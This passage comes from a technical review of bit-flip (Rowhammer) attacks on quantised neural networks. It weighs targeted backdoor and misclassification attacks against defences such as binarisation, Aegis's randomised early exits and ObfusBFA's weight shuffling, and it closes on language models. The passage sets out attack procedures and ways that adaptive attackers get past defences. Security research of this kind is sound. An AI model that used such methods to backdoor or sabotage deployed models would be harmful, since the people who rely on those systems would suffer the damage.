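Wang and colleagues state in their introduction that TBT needed 206 flips against an ordinary model but only 50 to reach a similar success rate against the binarised version. They cite the section containing the results above.

That section doesn't contain the count. Its tables give success rates at 50 flips, and its graph of success against the number of flips covers only VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. There, TBT already did better at 50 flips against the undefended model (65.9%) than against the binarised one (58.4%), so an attacker wouldn't need 206 flips to do as well against the undefended model. The count presumably comes from another network, which the paper doesn't name.

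A plausible explanation for the ratio is that binary weights take fewer flips to change. TBT doesn't try to minimise flips, and in its original tests it used about four to change an 8-bit weight. Changing a binary weight always takes one. If TBT altered 50 weights in both models, it would need about 200 flips in the 8-bit model and 50 in the binary one. The tests alongside TA-LBF fit this pattern, with TBT taking 246.7 flips against an 8-bit ResNet-20 and 118.2 against a 4-bit one.

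This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues don't say how many weights changed. If it is right, the saving is real for anyone who uses TBT, but much of it comes from TBT flipping more bits than it needs to. An attacker trying to minimise flips would concentrate on the top bits of the 8-bit weights and might need far fewer than 206.

### Counting the flips that T-BFA needs

Rakin and colleagues ran T-BFA on three versions of a CIFAR-10 network, apparently ResNet-20, judging by its accuracy. They ran the attack until it succeeded and counted the bit flips, so their test can show differences between the versions even though the success rate was at least 97.8% in every case.

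| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Flips to send every picture to one class | Flips to redirect one class, others ignored | Flips to redirect one class, others preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-bit | 91.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 8-bit with piecewise clustering | 91.3 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Binarised | 88.2 | 35.5 | 17 | 16 |

Binarisation raised the number of flips needed by a factor of 6.8 for the first attack, 3.9 for the second and 4.4 for the third. This contradicts the idea that binarised models are generally more vulnerable to targeted attacks.

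Clustering made little difference to the number of flips the first attack needed and more than doubled the number for the third. For the second, the number fell from 4.4 to 3.0, the only sign in this test of a hardened model becoming weaker. That drop is weak evidence, because the greedy search can evidently be off by a flip or two. Against the ordinary model, the attack that preserves the other classes took fewer flips than the one that ignores them, although its goal is harder.

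Even so, these results aren't reassuring for anyone who relies on binarisation. All the bit-flip counts are below 50, and Rakin and colleagues consider even the highest practical on a real machine. The damage was also less visible in the binarised network. When the attack tried to preserve the other classes, they were still classified with 73.0% accuracy, compared with 66.3% in the ordinary network, even though the binarised network started out less accurate.

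The 35.5 flips in the first column also matter for untargeted attacks, because sending every picture to one class brings CIFAR-10 accuracy down to 10%, which is what an untargeted attacker wants. By He and colleagues' factor of 19.3, ruining a binarised ResNet-20 should take roughly 200 to 400 flips, but T-BFA did it with 36. Part of the resistance measured with the ordinary search is therefore due to a weakness of that search.

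A second experiment by Rakin and colleagues supports the view that coarse weights make targeted attacks harder. They varied the number of bits per weight in ResNet-20 and ran the same three attacks between one pair of classes. They found no consistent trend between 8 and 4 bits, but with 2-bit weights the attacks needed 37.6, 17.6 and 19.6 flips, close to the binarised results. In the quantisation scheme from the first section, an intact 2-bit weight is −1, 0 or 1 step, and flipping its top bit moves it by two steps. Relative to the size of the weights, this is about the same change as reversing a binary weight. The 2-bit network also had a clean accuracy of 90.3%, two percentage points higher than the binarised network in the other test.

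### Clustered and wider models

The TA-LBF study tested two kinds of hardened model, one trained with the clustering penalty and one with twice as many channels. Each cell in the table below gives the average number of flips, with the success rate in brackets. All weights are 8-bit. TA-LBF and T-BFA had to change the model's answer for one chosen picture at a time, while TBT had to plant a backdoor for each target class.

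| Dataset, network and attack | Undefended | Clustered | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, TA-LBF | 5.6 (100%) | 18.9 (100%) | 8.8 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, T-BFA | 9.9 (98.7%) | 45.5 (98.6%) | 17.9 (98.7%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, TBT | 246.7 (97.3%) | 254.2 (52.3%) | 366.9 (89.5%) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, TA-LBF | 7.4 (100%) | 51.1 (100%) | 8.5 (100%) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, T-BFA | 24.6 (79.3%) | 273.6 (90.1%) | 40.2 (88.9%) |
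| ImageNet, ResNet-18, TBT | 577.4 (99.9%) | 1,184.1 (81.8%) | 1,138.3 (99.9%) |

Every attack needed more flips against both kinds of hardened model. On CIFAR-10, clustering more than tripled the number of flips TA-LBF needed and cut TBT's success rate by almost half. With the penalty ten times as strong, TBT succeeded 10.1% of the time, no better than chance with ten classes, but the network's clean accuracy dropped from 92.2% to 85.7%.

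The table's sevenfold increase in flips for TA-LBF is unreliable and probably overstates the protection. TA-LBF searches for a solution within a limit on flips, and raises the limit if it fails. The limit started at 50 for the clustered ImageNet model, but at 5 for the undefended one. The attacks on the clustered model used 51.1 flips on average, with a standard deviation of only 4.3, which suggests that most of them used about as many flips as the limit allowed. Some might have succeeded with far fewer. T-BFA had no such limit, and its flip count rose elevenfold on the same model, so clustering did make the attack harder.

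Clustering also reduced accuracy more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 fell from 69.5% to 63.6% on ImageNet, while ResNet-20 lost about one point on CIFAR-10. The wider networks were more accurate than the originals but protected only slightly against TA-LBF.

### Backdoors in real memory

*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* reached a different conclusion about clustering, using an attack designed for the limits of real memory. In the memory the researchers profiled, a typical 4-kilobyte page had about 34 weak cells out of 32,768. An attacker searching 128 megabytes of it will almost certainly find a page where one chosen bit can flip. The chance of finding a page where two chosen bits can both flip is about 3%, and for three bits it is 0.003%. The attack therefore flips at most one bit per page.

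1. Divide the model's weights into as many groups as there are flips to make, so that no two flips share a page.
2. In each group, pick the weight with the largest gradient.
3. Adjust those weights, and the trigger with them, so that the network classifies ordinary pictures correctly and pictures with the trigger as the target class.
4. Where an adjusted weight differs from the original in several bits, keep only the highest change. If 1101 has become 1010, the last three bits differ, and the attacker flips only the first of those three, giving 1001.
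5. Repeat from the second step, so that later adjustments can make up for the changes just discarded.

Ten flips in real memory gave a success rate of 92.7% against an undefended 8-bit ResNet-20, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 89.0%. TBT had found 44 flips for the same network, but they were all in one page, so only one was possible and the success rate was 4.7%.

The researchers report that neither clustering nor weight reconstruction stopped their attack. Binarisation did, but it significantly reduced accuracy. It likely worked because a binarised model has few pages. A binarised ResNet-20 would have about nine pages, one too few for ten flips. A binarised ResNet-32 would have about 15, while the attack used 95 flips on the 8-bit version.

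This would not protect every network. A binarised ResNet-18 would still have more than enough pages for the 99 flips the attack used on the 8-bit version. The attacker also sets the number of flips in advance, so the counts for the 8-bit networks aren't minimums, and a backdoor in a binarised network might need more or fewer flips.

Attackers can also exceed the page limit. Wang and colleagues flipped several bits in one page by forcing the operating system to move the page out to disk and back. Each time, the page kept its earlier flips and could return to a different place in memory, where a different bit was weak. With ten flips made this way, TBT achieved a 77.8% success rate against an undefended ResNet-32 on Tiny-ImageNet. This method gets around the protection that a small model offers, but each flip takes longer.

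### Weaker than before, or less well protected?

Taken literally, "more vulnerable to targeted attacks" means that hardening makes a targeted attacker's task easier, which would be a reason not to harden a model at all. The phrase can also mean that hardening helps less against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones. The defence is then still worth having, but its advertised strength is misleading.

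The evidence for the second meaning is much better, at least for binarisation. He and colleagues needed 19.3 times as many flips to ruin a binarised ResNet-20 with the untargeted search, while Rakin and colleagues' targeted attacks (T-BFA) needed between 3.9 and 6.8 times as many. Rakin and colleagues also conclude that binarisation improves robustness against T-BFA, but less than against untargeted attacks. They attribute this to T-BFA being the stronger attack.

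The contrast is greater for RA-BNN. Its accuracy on ImageNet was still 37.1% after 5,000 untargeted flips, whereas Wang and colleagues used 50 flips to redirect almost every picture they chose. The datasets and networks differ, so the ratio between the two flip counts would mean little, but someone who read only the first result would badly overestimate how safe any particular picture was.

Clustering doesn't clearly fit even the second meaning. It roughly doubled the number of flips needed for Park and colleagues' untargeted attack, and more than tripled the number needed for TA-LBF, a targeted attack, on CIFAR-10. The backdoor attack in *Don't Knock!* succeeded against clustering, but so did an attack on overall accuracy in the same paper.

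### What one flip is worth

A calculation shows why binarising the last layer ought to make targeted attacks harder. Suppose a picture's true class leads the target class by 6 points, and the features the attacker uses all have the value 2. The largest weight in the last layer is 0.6, and the average weight has a magnitude of 0.1.

With 8-bit weights, one step is 0.6/127, or about 0.0047. Flipping a top bit moves a weight by 128 steps:

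$$128\times\frac{0.6}{127}\times 2\approx 1.21$$

Each flip closes about 1.2 points of the gap, so five are enough.

In the binarised version, each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1 if the layer uses the average magnitude as its scale, which is a common choice. A flip reverses the sign and changes the weight by 0.2:

$$2\times 0.1\times 2=0.4$$

Closing the gap now takes 15 flips, three times as many as before. Rakin and colleagues measured a similar factor, about four, for redirecting one class. A defence can therefore help and still leave the model exposed, because 15 flips are well within a budget of 50 flips.

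The calculation implies that binarisation should never make a last-layer attack easier, but Wang and colleagues found that it often did. If the calculation is right, their experiments must differ from the example in some way. Neither they nor Rakin and colleagues tested an explanation, so what follows is inference.

### Was the last layer binary?

Many binary networks keep the last layer at higher precision. If Wang and colleagues' models did too, TBT and TA-LBF would have targeted 8-bit weights there. In the example, a flip in that layer would still make a difference of 1.2 points, and binarising the other layers would not directly protect it.

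This would explain why hardening didn't help, but not why it sometimes hurt. For it to hurt, retraining would also have to change the features that reach the last layer. If those features were 3 instead of 2, each flip would narrow the gap by 1.8 points, and four flips would be enough. Retraining could just as easily make the features smaller, which might be why the results vary so much.

The evidence conflicts on whether the last layer was binary. Wang and colleagues write that the method converts only part of the parameters, and they report setting TBT to change ten weights. In a binary last layer, ten weights allow at most ten flips, which doesn't fit a budget of 50 unless they changed the setting for those models. But the fall from 206 flips to 50 makes most sense if the last layer was binary.

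### Smaller margins

Binary networks are less accurate, so their correct answers may also have smaller margins. In the example, five flips would be enough against the binarised network only if the gap were 2 points or less, a third of the original. Four flips would be enough if the gap were 1.5.

The accuracy figures don't support shrinking margins as the main cause. If they were, one would expect the networks that lost the most accuracy to have the largest increases in TBT's success rate. Binarisation lowered accuracy least for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 on STL-10 and ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, by between 1.3 and 2.3 points, but these three networks had the largest increases. ResNet-32 on Tiny-ImageNet lost the most accuracy, 11 points, and had the largest decrease in TBT's success rate. Accuracy is only a rough guide to margins, however, since a network can classify a picture correctly by a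 lot or by a little.

### Attacks tuned for 8-bit weights

The attacks may also have worked less well on the undefended models than they could have. TA-LBF's low success rate against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 suggests this most directly. If the search often failed for technical reasons in 8-bit models and found solutions more easily in binary ones, the success rate would be higher for the binary models even though they were harder to change.

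TBT could produce a similar effect by wasting flips on low bits, which a binary layer does not have. In an 8-bit weight, flipping a bit in a random position moves the weight by about 32 steps on average, compared with 128 for the top bit. In the example, a change of that average size closes 0.3 points of the gap, so an attacker who chose bit positions at random would need 20 flips against the 8-bit layer and 15 against the binary one.

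It is unclear whether TBT chose its bits that poorly at 50 flips. For their test on a physical machine, Wang and colleagues list the ten bits they flipped in ResNet-32, each in a different weight. Six were top bits, one was the second-highest, and three were low bits with almost no effect. The average change was 84 steps, about twice the change from a binary flip in the example. TBT produced more change per flip there than a random choice would have, but its other published counts, at about four flips per weight, suggest that it doesn't always.

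ProFlip's settings suit 8-bit weights too. It tries 10 or 20 values between the smallest and largest weight, depending on the dataset, and keeps the best, but a binary weight has only one other value. This may have made ProFlip weaker against the binarised models. If so, some of the decreases in its column are due more to the attack's settings than to the defence.

A direct test would compare two binarised copies of the same network, one with an 8-bit last layer and one with a binary last layer, by counting the flips each attack needs to succeed. If only the copy with the 8-bit layer were as easy to attack as the undefended network, the remedy would be to binarise that layer too, which would lower accuracy somewhat further.

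## Can a defence stop targeted attacks without a trusted checker?

Targeted attackers favour the last layer because every input has to pass through it. Wang and colleagues designed Aegis so that small classifiers attached to earlier layers classify most inputs before they reach the last one. Aegis randomly chooses which classifiers can produce the output, so an attacker can't know in advance which ones to corrupt. It doesn't compare the weights with a reference or change the original weights.

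### How an input leaves early

Aegis builds on the shallow-deep network, a 2019 design meant to save computing time by adding early exits, points where the network can give an answer without running its remaining layers. Many pictures can be classified halfway through a network, and running the remaining layers occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one. Aegis uses these early exits for security.

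1. Freeze the trained model, so that none of its weights change.
2. Attach an internal classifier to each of a number of hidden layers. It has one convolutional layer and one layer that turns features into class scores. Train only these classifiers.
3. For each new input, draw $q$ exits at random from the internal classifiers and the model's own last layer.
4. Run the network and compute the class probabilities at each drawn exit, starting with the shallowest. Stop at the first exit whose highest probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and use its answer.
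5. If no drawn exit passes the threshold, use the answer from the deepest one.

Wang and colleagues drew three to five exits and set the threshold between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the network and dataset. They chose these values on clean data, aiming for high accuracy and an even spread of inputs across the exits.

If a network has 15 exits and the defence picks three at random, the last layer is among them 20% of the time. Even then, its output is used only if neither of the other two exits gives a confident prediction. Flips in the last layer can therefore affect at most one answer in five. In the earlier test on a physical machine, Aegis cut the success rate of TBT, the last-layer backdoor attack, from 77.8% to 2.0%.

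### Training the exits on a damaged network

Early exits help less when the attacker flips bits in a hidden layer, because the damage reaches every exit after that layer. Aegis therefore trains the internal classifiers at these exits to tolerate damaged features.

The defender makes a copy of the model and damages it much as progressive bit search would, flipping the bits with the largest gradients over several rounds. This doesn't require knowing which attack to expect. Each training picture then goes through both the intact model and the damaged copy. If $F_i(x)$ and $\hat F_i(x)$ are the features at layer $i$ in the two models, and $l$ is the correct label, the internal classifier $C_i$ learns to reduce

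$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(C_i(F_i(x)),l\big)+\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(C_i(\hat F_i(x)),l\big)$$

The second term rewards the classifier for giving the right answer from damaged features. The defender discards the damaged copy after training.

Training the internal classifiers was 3.2 to 8.2 times as fast as training the whole model. But it requires labelled data, and Wang and colleagues use the original training set. They object to binarisation because a defender may lack this data. The same objection applies to Aegis, though less strongly, since small classifiers could probably learn from a smaller set.

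### What an adaptive attacker has to do

An attacker who knows about the exits can include all of them in the loss. For TBT, with a trigger $\Delta$ and a target class $t$, Wang and colleagues used

$$\mathcal{L}^{*}=\mathcal{L}_{TBT}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(C_i(x),l\big)+\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(C_i(x+\Delta),t\big)\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of internal classifiers. The attacker now has to plant the same backdoor at every exit. TBT normally changes ten weights in the last layer, so with 15 exits it would have to change 150, at a cost of at least 150 flips. A budget of 50 allows only three flips per exit.

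They adapted TA-LBF, the attack on single pictures, in the same way. They also gave ProFlip, which can choose weights in any layer, a loss that covers all the exits. But ProFlip's flips tend to concentrate in one layer, so exits before that layer keep working.

The table gives attack success rates in percent at 50 flips, averaged over the eight combinations of network and dataset from the previous section. "Fixed exits" means the shallow-deep network without the random draw or the special training.

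| Attack | Undefended | Fixed exits, ordinary attack | Aegis, ordinary attack | Fixed exits, adaptive attack | Aegis, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 80 | 38 | 17 | 72 | 41 |
| TA-LBF | 81 | 26 | 10 | 93 | 31 |
| ProFlip | 88 | 53 | 22 | 75 | 37 |

Aegis kept the success rate of ordinary attacks below 30% in 22 of 24 cases. In the other two, it was 33.9% and 36.0%. Aegis did far better than the binarised models in the same tests.

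Adaptive attackers succeed much more often. The adaptive TA-LBF redirected 60.8% of the chosen pictures in a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary version. Aegis held the adaptive TBT below 40% in four of the eight cases in Wang and colleagues' table, though they write that it did so in most. The highest rate was 58.1%. Against the adaptive attacks, Aegis reduced success rates by an average factor of between 2 and 2.6, compared with the factor of 5 to 10 that Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract.

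The CIFAR-10 result is roughly what we would expect if each exit takes about six flips, as the last layer of an undefended ResNet-20 does. At that rate, 50 flips are enough to corrupt eight exits, which could be a majority. TA-LBF did much worse against ResNet-32 on STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (10.2% and 16.2%), perhaps because each exit took more flips there.

Wang and colleagues also adapted ProFlip to flip bits only in the first three hidden layers, so that the damage would reach almost every exit. This version beat the adaptive ProFlip in six of eight cases, with success rates of up to 51.7%, but they conclude that it isn't an effective way around Aegis. Its main weakness is that it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 6 to 28 points, which an operator should notice.

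Allowing more bit flips helps some attacks more than others. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, raising the limit to 500 flips brought ProFlip up to 58.3%, but the ordinary TBT and TA-LBF stayed below 13% because extra flips in the last layer don't make more inputs reach that layer.

### How much the random draw adds

Fixed exits stop many ordinary attacks but fail against an attacker who knows about them. In four of the 24 cases, they did slightly better than Aegis. On CIFAR-100, more than 75% of pictures left a VGG-16 through three of its fixed exits, so the adaptive attacker could aim most of the flips at those three. The adaptive TA-LBF attack succeeded on 78% to 100% of pictures, depending on the network and dataset.

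For all four VGG-16 networks, the adaptive TA-LBF was more successful against fixed exits than against the undefended model. The baselines for that attack on VGG-16 are suspiciously low, as explained in the previous section, so this may not mean that extra exits weaken a network, but it does show that they help little by themselves.

Attacks succeeded less often against Aegis than against fixed exits in all 24 adaptive tests. In the ProFlip results, most of the protection comes from drawing the exits at random. The ordinary attack's average success rate fell from 53% with fixed exits to 29% with random ones, and to 22% when Wang and colleagues added the special training. The adaptive attack's rate fell from 75% to 46% and then to 37%. The training lowered the rate in every case, by between 2 and 18 points.

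Drawing new exits for every input gives an attacker who can resubmit the same picture a new chance each time. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 67% of the time. The real figure would be lower if the attack fails on some pictures at nearly every exit. This matters for a face-recognition lock that allows several tries, but much less for a system that processes each picture once.

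### The costs, and untargeted attacks

Aegis lowered accuracy by 0.28 to 1.96 percentage points, and on every network the loss was smaller than with binarisation or RA-BNN. It also made inference faster because most inputs skipped the later layers. On two small computers, a Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, the average inference took 46% to 59% of the original time.

But the classifiers take up memory. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 grew from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes, and ResNet-32 more than tripled, from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes. Either model fits easily on a device with 4 gigabytes of memory, but as with RA-BNN, the extra memory pages could help an attacker limited to one flip per page.

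Wang and colleagues designed Aegis to defend against targeted attacks, but they also tested it against the ordinary untargeted search, counting the bit flips needed to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing.

| Dataset | Network | Flips, undefended | Flips, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 20 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 24 | 74 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 7 | 269 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 39 | 79 |
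| STL-10 | ResNet-32 | 13 | 39 |
| STL-10 | VGG-16 | 117 | 3,068 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-32 | 17 | 64 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-16 | 68 | 143 |

The largest improvement is 38-fold, from 7 flips to 269, and the smallest is twofold. In one case, ResNet-32 on STL-10, the attack still succeeds within a limit of 50 flips. But Aegis made both kinds of attack harder in these tests, so protecting against one kind doesn't have to weaken protection against the other.

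### What Aegis trusts

Wang and colleagues say Aegis needs no additional reliable program or hardware protection. This is fair by the standard that RADAR's check meets, because the code that randomly picks the exits is part of inference. Aegis also has no stored reference to protect, and the attacker may read and corrupt its internal classifiers like any other weights.

But the attacker must not learn the random numbers in time to use them. Finding out afterwards which exits an input used is little help, because flips take seconds or minutes and each draw is over in a fraction of a second. Predicting the next draw would be far more useful. Programs usually get random numbers from a generator that computes each one from an internal state. An attacker who could read that state could corrupt a single exit and submit the trigger only when that exit would produce the output. Wang and colleagues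 rule this out by assuming perfect random numbers, so a real deployment would need a cryptographic generator, not the default one in a machine-learning library.

The code that selects the exit must also stay intact. It compares a probability with the threshold, which typically compiles to a conditional jump, an instruction that uses the result to choose what the program runs next. *ObfusBFA* notes that a single bit flip can reverse such a jump, which would make Aegis reject confident exits and accept unconfident ones. Wang and colleagues attacked only weights, so their results don't cover attacks on this code.

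### Are the exits always evenly used?

*An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024), a coursework project at the University of Toronto, tested Aegis on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is much easier to classify than the original four datasets. Exits were no longer spread evenly across the layers and shifted towards the early ones, particularly in ResNet-32.

The reason lies in the exit rule. Two things pull in opposite directions, since the rule prefers the shallowest confident exit, while difficult pictures need deeper layers before any exit is confident. On an easy dataset, early exits are already confident and the second effect disappears. Suppose all 15 exits in the earlier example always pass the threshold. The shallowest of the three drawn exits then always answers, and the chance that it is one of the first five is

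$$1-\frac{\binom{10}{3}}{\binom{15}{3}}=1-\frac{120}{455}\approx 74\%$$

An attacker with 50 flips could use ten on each of those five exits instead of three on each of 15. Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure in their appendix. With a low threshold of 0.7 and eight drawn exits, most inputs would leave early, and an adaptive attacker could target the most-used exits. Smaller changes to the settings changed the success rates by only about two points.

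If the network's task is easy, a defender could fix this by drawing a single exit, which makes the distribution exactly even. Accuracy would fall if the early exits were poor, but they should perform well on easy data.

Saragih and colleagues also compared the special training with ordinary data augmentation, which trains the classifiers on rotated, shifted, rescaled, blurred or partly erased pictures. They attacked each version with the ordinary ProFlip, flipping 50 bits. All the internal classifiers were trained on MNIST, but two of the underlying networks had been trained on CIFAR-10.

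| Network (dataset of the frozen model) | Success with neither (%) | Success with special training (%) | Success with augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 (MNIST) | 34.9 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| VGG-16 (MNIST) | 11.6 | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-32 (CIFAR-10) | 14.9 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 15.2 | 14.4 | 10.6 |

Augmentation beat the special training in all four cases, but only the first row shows a clear gap. An intact network already puts about 10% of MNIST pictures in any given class, because they belong there, so rates between 10% and 15% may reflect attacks that hardly worked. The study also didn't try an adaptive attack, the kind the special training helped most against in the original tests.

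The special training may have side effects, since in three of four networks it lowered accuracy on pictures altered by noise, blur or small rotations, compared with internal classifiers trained without it. Augmentation, which trains on altered pictures, did far better, as expected given that the test pictures had mostly the same alterations as the training pictures. Simple augmentation takes little enough computation that anyone deploying Aegis could reasonably try both.

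### ObfusBFA: moving the weights

ObfusBFA first appeared in 2025, with a further version at HOST 2026, a hardware security conference. Two of its three authors had worked on Aegis. ObfusBFA relies on the first section's finding that random flips hardly affect a quantised network. If a defender shifts the weights to new positions in memory, an attacker who chose specific positions to flip will hit essentially random bits.

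Operating systems already randomise where a program's memory begins, but a model's weights keep their order and spacing. *ObfusBFA* changes that spacing by adding parts that do nothing.

The defence inserts a dummy layer after an activation function. This layer multiplies the features by the identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. Dummy neurons are extra neurons whose incoming weights are all zero, and the next layer multiplies their outputs by zero. Suppose the next layer stores its weights row by row, with 256 one-byte weights per row. The sixth weight in the eleventh row then has 2,565 bytes before it. Adding three dummy neurons lengthens every row to 259 weights, so the same weight now has 2,595 bytes before it. An attacker who flips a bit at the old position hits a weight in the tenth row instead. Every layer stored later in memory also moves.

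Before choosing where to insert dummy parts, the defence ranks the weights by gradient to find the most vulnerable ones. It then generates a random pattern and checks that no vulnerable weight has moved to an address that previously held another vulnerable weight. If one has, it generates a new pattern. Generating a pattern took 0.2 seconds on average.

Dummy parts add bits that an attacker could hit by accident. A single flip in a dummy neuron is harmless, because either its input weights or its output weights are still zero. A dummy layer is less safe, because flipping the top bit of a zero weight can effectively subtract one feature from another. With 8-bit weights, the flip turns the zero into −128, which is about minus one because the layer stores a one as 127. The researchers argue that such accidents are rare because dummy weights are a negligible share of the total.

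ObfusBFA also protects the program's code by inserting do-nothing instructions before the jumps an attacker might want to reverse. The researchers reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in a mathematics library, one at a time, and only 85 reversals lowered ResNet-50's accuracy.

### What the ObfusBFA tests measured

In tests of untargeted attacks on five networks, 10 to 30 flips cut accuracy to between 0.1% and 19.8% without the defence, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original with it. Attacks of 113 to 156 flips lowered accuracy by four to six points on three protected networks, so enough badly aimed flips still do some harm.

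The targeted tests used up to five image classifiers for each attack.

| Attack | Flips | Success without defence (%) | Success with ObfusBFA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-BFA | 3–20 | 99.7–100 | 0.1–21.4 |
| TBT | 97–147 | 76.8–100 | 0–8.1 |
| TA-LBF | 9–19 | 100 | 0–2.7 |
| OneFlip | 1 | 100 | 0 |

*ObfusBFA* reports a change in accuracy of at most 0.02 points and 6.6% more inference time for ResNet-20. The defence needs no retraining, so it is easier to apply than binarisation or Aegis.

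The ObfusBFA paper reports that TBT succeeded 8.1% of the time against ObfusBFA and 19.9% against Aegis, both on ResNet-32 and CIFAR-10. The Aegis figure is identical to the one in Wang and colleagues' paper, so the ObfusBFA researchers probably copied it instead of running Aegis on their own network. Their ResNet-32 had an accuracy of 84.4%, while the one in the Aegis tests had 92.8%, and the flip counts also differed.

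The two defences also assume different attackers. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the whole protected model, including every internal classifier. The attacker in the ObfusBFA tests knows the original weights and the method but can't see the transformed model. The adaptive version of the attack therefore flips more bits around each old position, up to 11 places on either side. TBT and TA-LBF remained below 9%, and the highest rate for T-BFA was 22.9%. But in the example above, three dummy neurons moved a weight by 30 bytes within a single layer. A search of 11 places on either side would miss it, so the test is little evidence of how ObfusBFA would fare against an attacker who can work out the new layout.

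ObfusBFA can change the pattern regularly, such as every ten minutes. According to the HOST paper, this is frequent enough because flipping bits with Rowhammer can take hours. But Yao and colleagues flipped 20 bits in 96 seconds. An attacker who quickly learned the current layout could finish well before it changed, so the defence also depends on keeping the layout secret.

That secret is harder to keep than Aegis's. Aegis uses each draw once, while ObfusBFA's layout stays in memory for minutes, and anyone who can read the weights can find it. The researchers tried to recover bit locations with one side-channel attack and got only 0.7% right, but *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* describes an attack that uses Rowhammer itself to read weight bits, with recovery rates of up to 90% in the evaluations it cites. It is not known whether an attacker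 could read enough of a large model in ten minutes.

### Attacks that don't need exact positions

The same 2026 paper introduces CoarseHammer, an untargeted attack that challenges the idea that random flips are harmless. Flips spread over all the bits of a quantised model are harmless because nearly all of those bits belong to 8-bit weights. CoarseHammer is instead aimed at the few small sets of numbers that quantised models keep at higher precision.

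In image classifiers, they are mostly biases, constants that the network adds to every output of a channel. Integer-only models commonly store each bias in 32 bits, and flipping bit $k$ changes the bias by $2^k$ quantization steps. Suppose a channel's sums normally lie between −65,536 and 65,536 steps. Flipping any of the top 15 bits changes every sum by at least 131,072 steps, enough to push the whole channel to or beyond one end of its range. Almost half of the bits are therefore worth flipping, and the attacker can find them without knowing the bias's value or using a gradient.

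When the researchers flipped random bits in these high-precision numbers, all ten models they tested fell to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. The successful runs took a median of 24 flips or fewer. In their attack on a real machine, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95.9% to a median of 9.3%, and ResNet-50's fell from 96.1% to 21.6%.

The physical attack is also easier when the attacker will accept any bit. In a simulation of very sturdy memory, with one weak cell in every 100 million, the chance of being able to flip one particular bit was 0.26%, while the chance of being able to flip at least one bias bit was about 95% or higher.

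Two existing defences did little against the attack. Limiting each layer's activations to their normal range had no effect on the success rate, because a saturated channel is still within that range. DeepDyve's second network flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack, but rerunning the corrupted main network didn't correct the answers.

The paper argues that ObfusBFA and HammerDodger, another defence that moves weights around, would also fail, because CoarseHammer doesn't use the positions they hide. This is convincing for individual bits, because ObfusBFA only works if misdirected flips land somewhere harmless, which they won't in a page full of biases.

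But CoarseHammer still has to get the page holding the biases onto vulnerable memory. It loads a dummy model with the same structure many times and records when that page is assigned its place in memory. The timing depends on the shapes of the stored arrays, which ObfusBFA changes at random each time it loads the model. An attacker would first have to work out the new shapes, or else cover many more possible places. The researchers didn't test CoarseHammer against ObfusBFA, so it is unknown how much the changing shapes would slow it down.

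Early bias flips could also be a problem for Aegis, even though it hides no positions. A saturated channel near the input damages the features at every later exit, including whichever exits the defence picks at random. Its special training prepares the exits for damage from the bits with the largest gradients, which might not include bias bits. Nobody has published a test of early bias flips against Aegis either.

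The case against hiding bit positions is much weaker for targeted attacks, because the attacker still has to know where the right bits are. CoarseHammer can push a channel to its limit, but an attacker can't use it to choose which wrong answer the network gives or to keep its answers to other inputs correct. An earlier attack caused a targeted error by changing a single bias, but the attacker had to choose which bias to change and by how much.

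## Does the trade-off hold for language models and compiled models?

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of image classifier on four datasets of fairly small images. Language models can have thousands of times as many weights as these classifiers. Some networks run as compiled programs instead of inside a framework such as PyTorch, which builds the calculation from a description of the network at run time. Each of these settings rules out some of the defences covered so far and gives the attacker new options.

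### One flip among billions of weights

A model with billions of weights usually survives random bit flips. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped about 15.7 million random bits in an 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with roughly seven billion weights, and the model remained usable in 966 of 1,000 trials. They measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and counted anything above 100 as a failure. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely options.

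Flipping one carefully chosen bit raised the same model's perplexity from 6.13 to 428,000. One flip raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B, another model of that size, from 5.18 to about 21,800. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) cites an attack that cut an 8-bit Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 67.3% to zero with three flips.

Liu and Chen trace these failures to a few very large activations. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, and its linear layers multiply those numbers by weights. If a flip changes a weight by $\Delta W$, the output changes by

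$$\Delta y = x_j\,\Delta W$$

where $x_j$ is the number that the weight multiplies. In OPT-125M, a small language model, one position in the list reached about 6, while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A flip in a weight attached to that position does at least 30 times as much damage as the same flip next to it. All three one-bit failures that Liu and Chen examined involved positions among the top 0.3% of their layer by size.

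### Hardening a finished model

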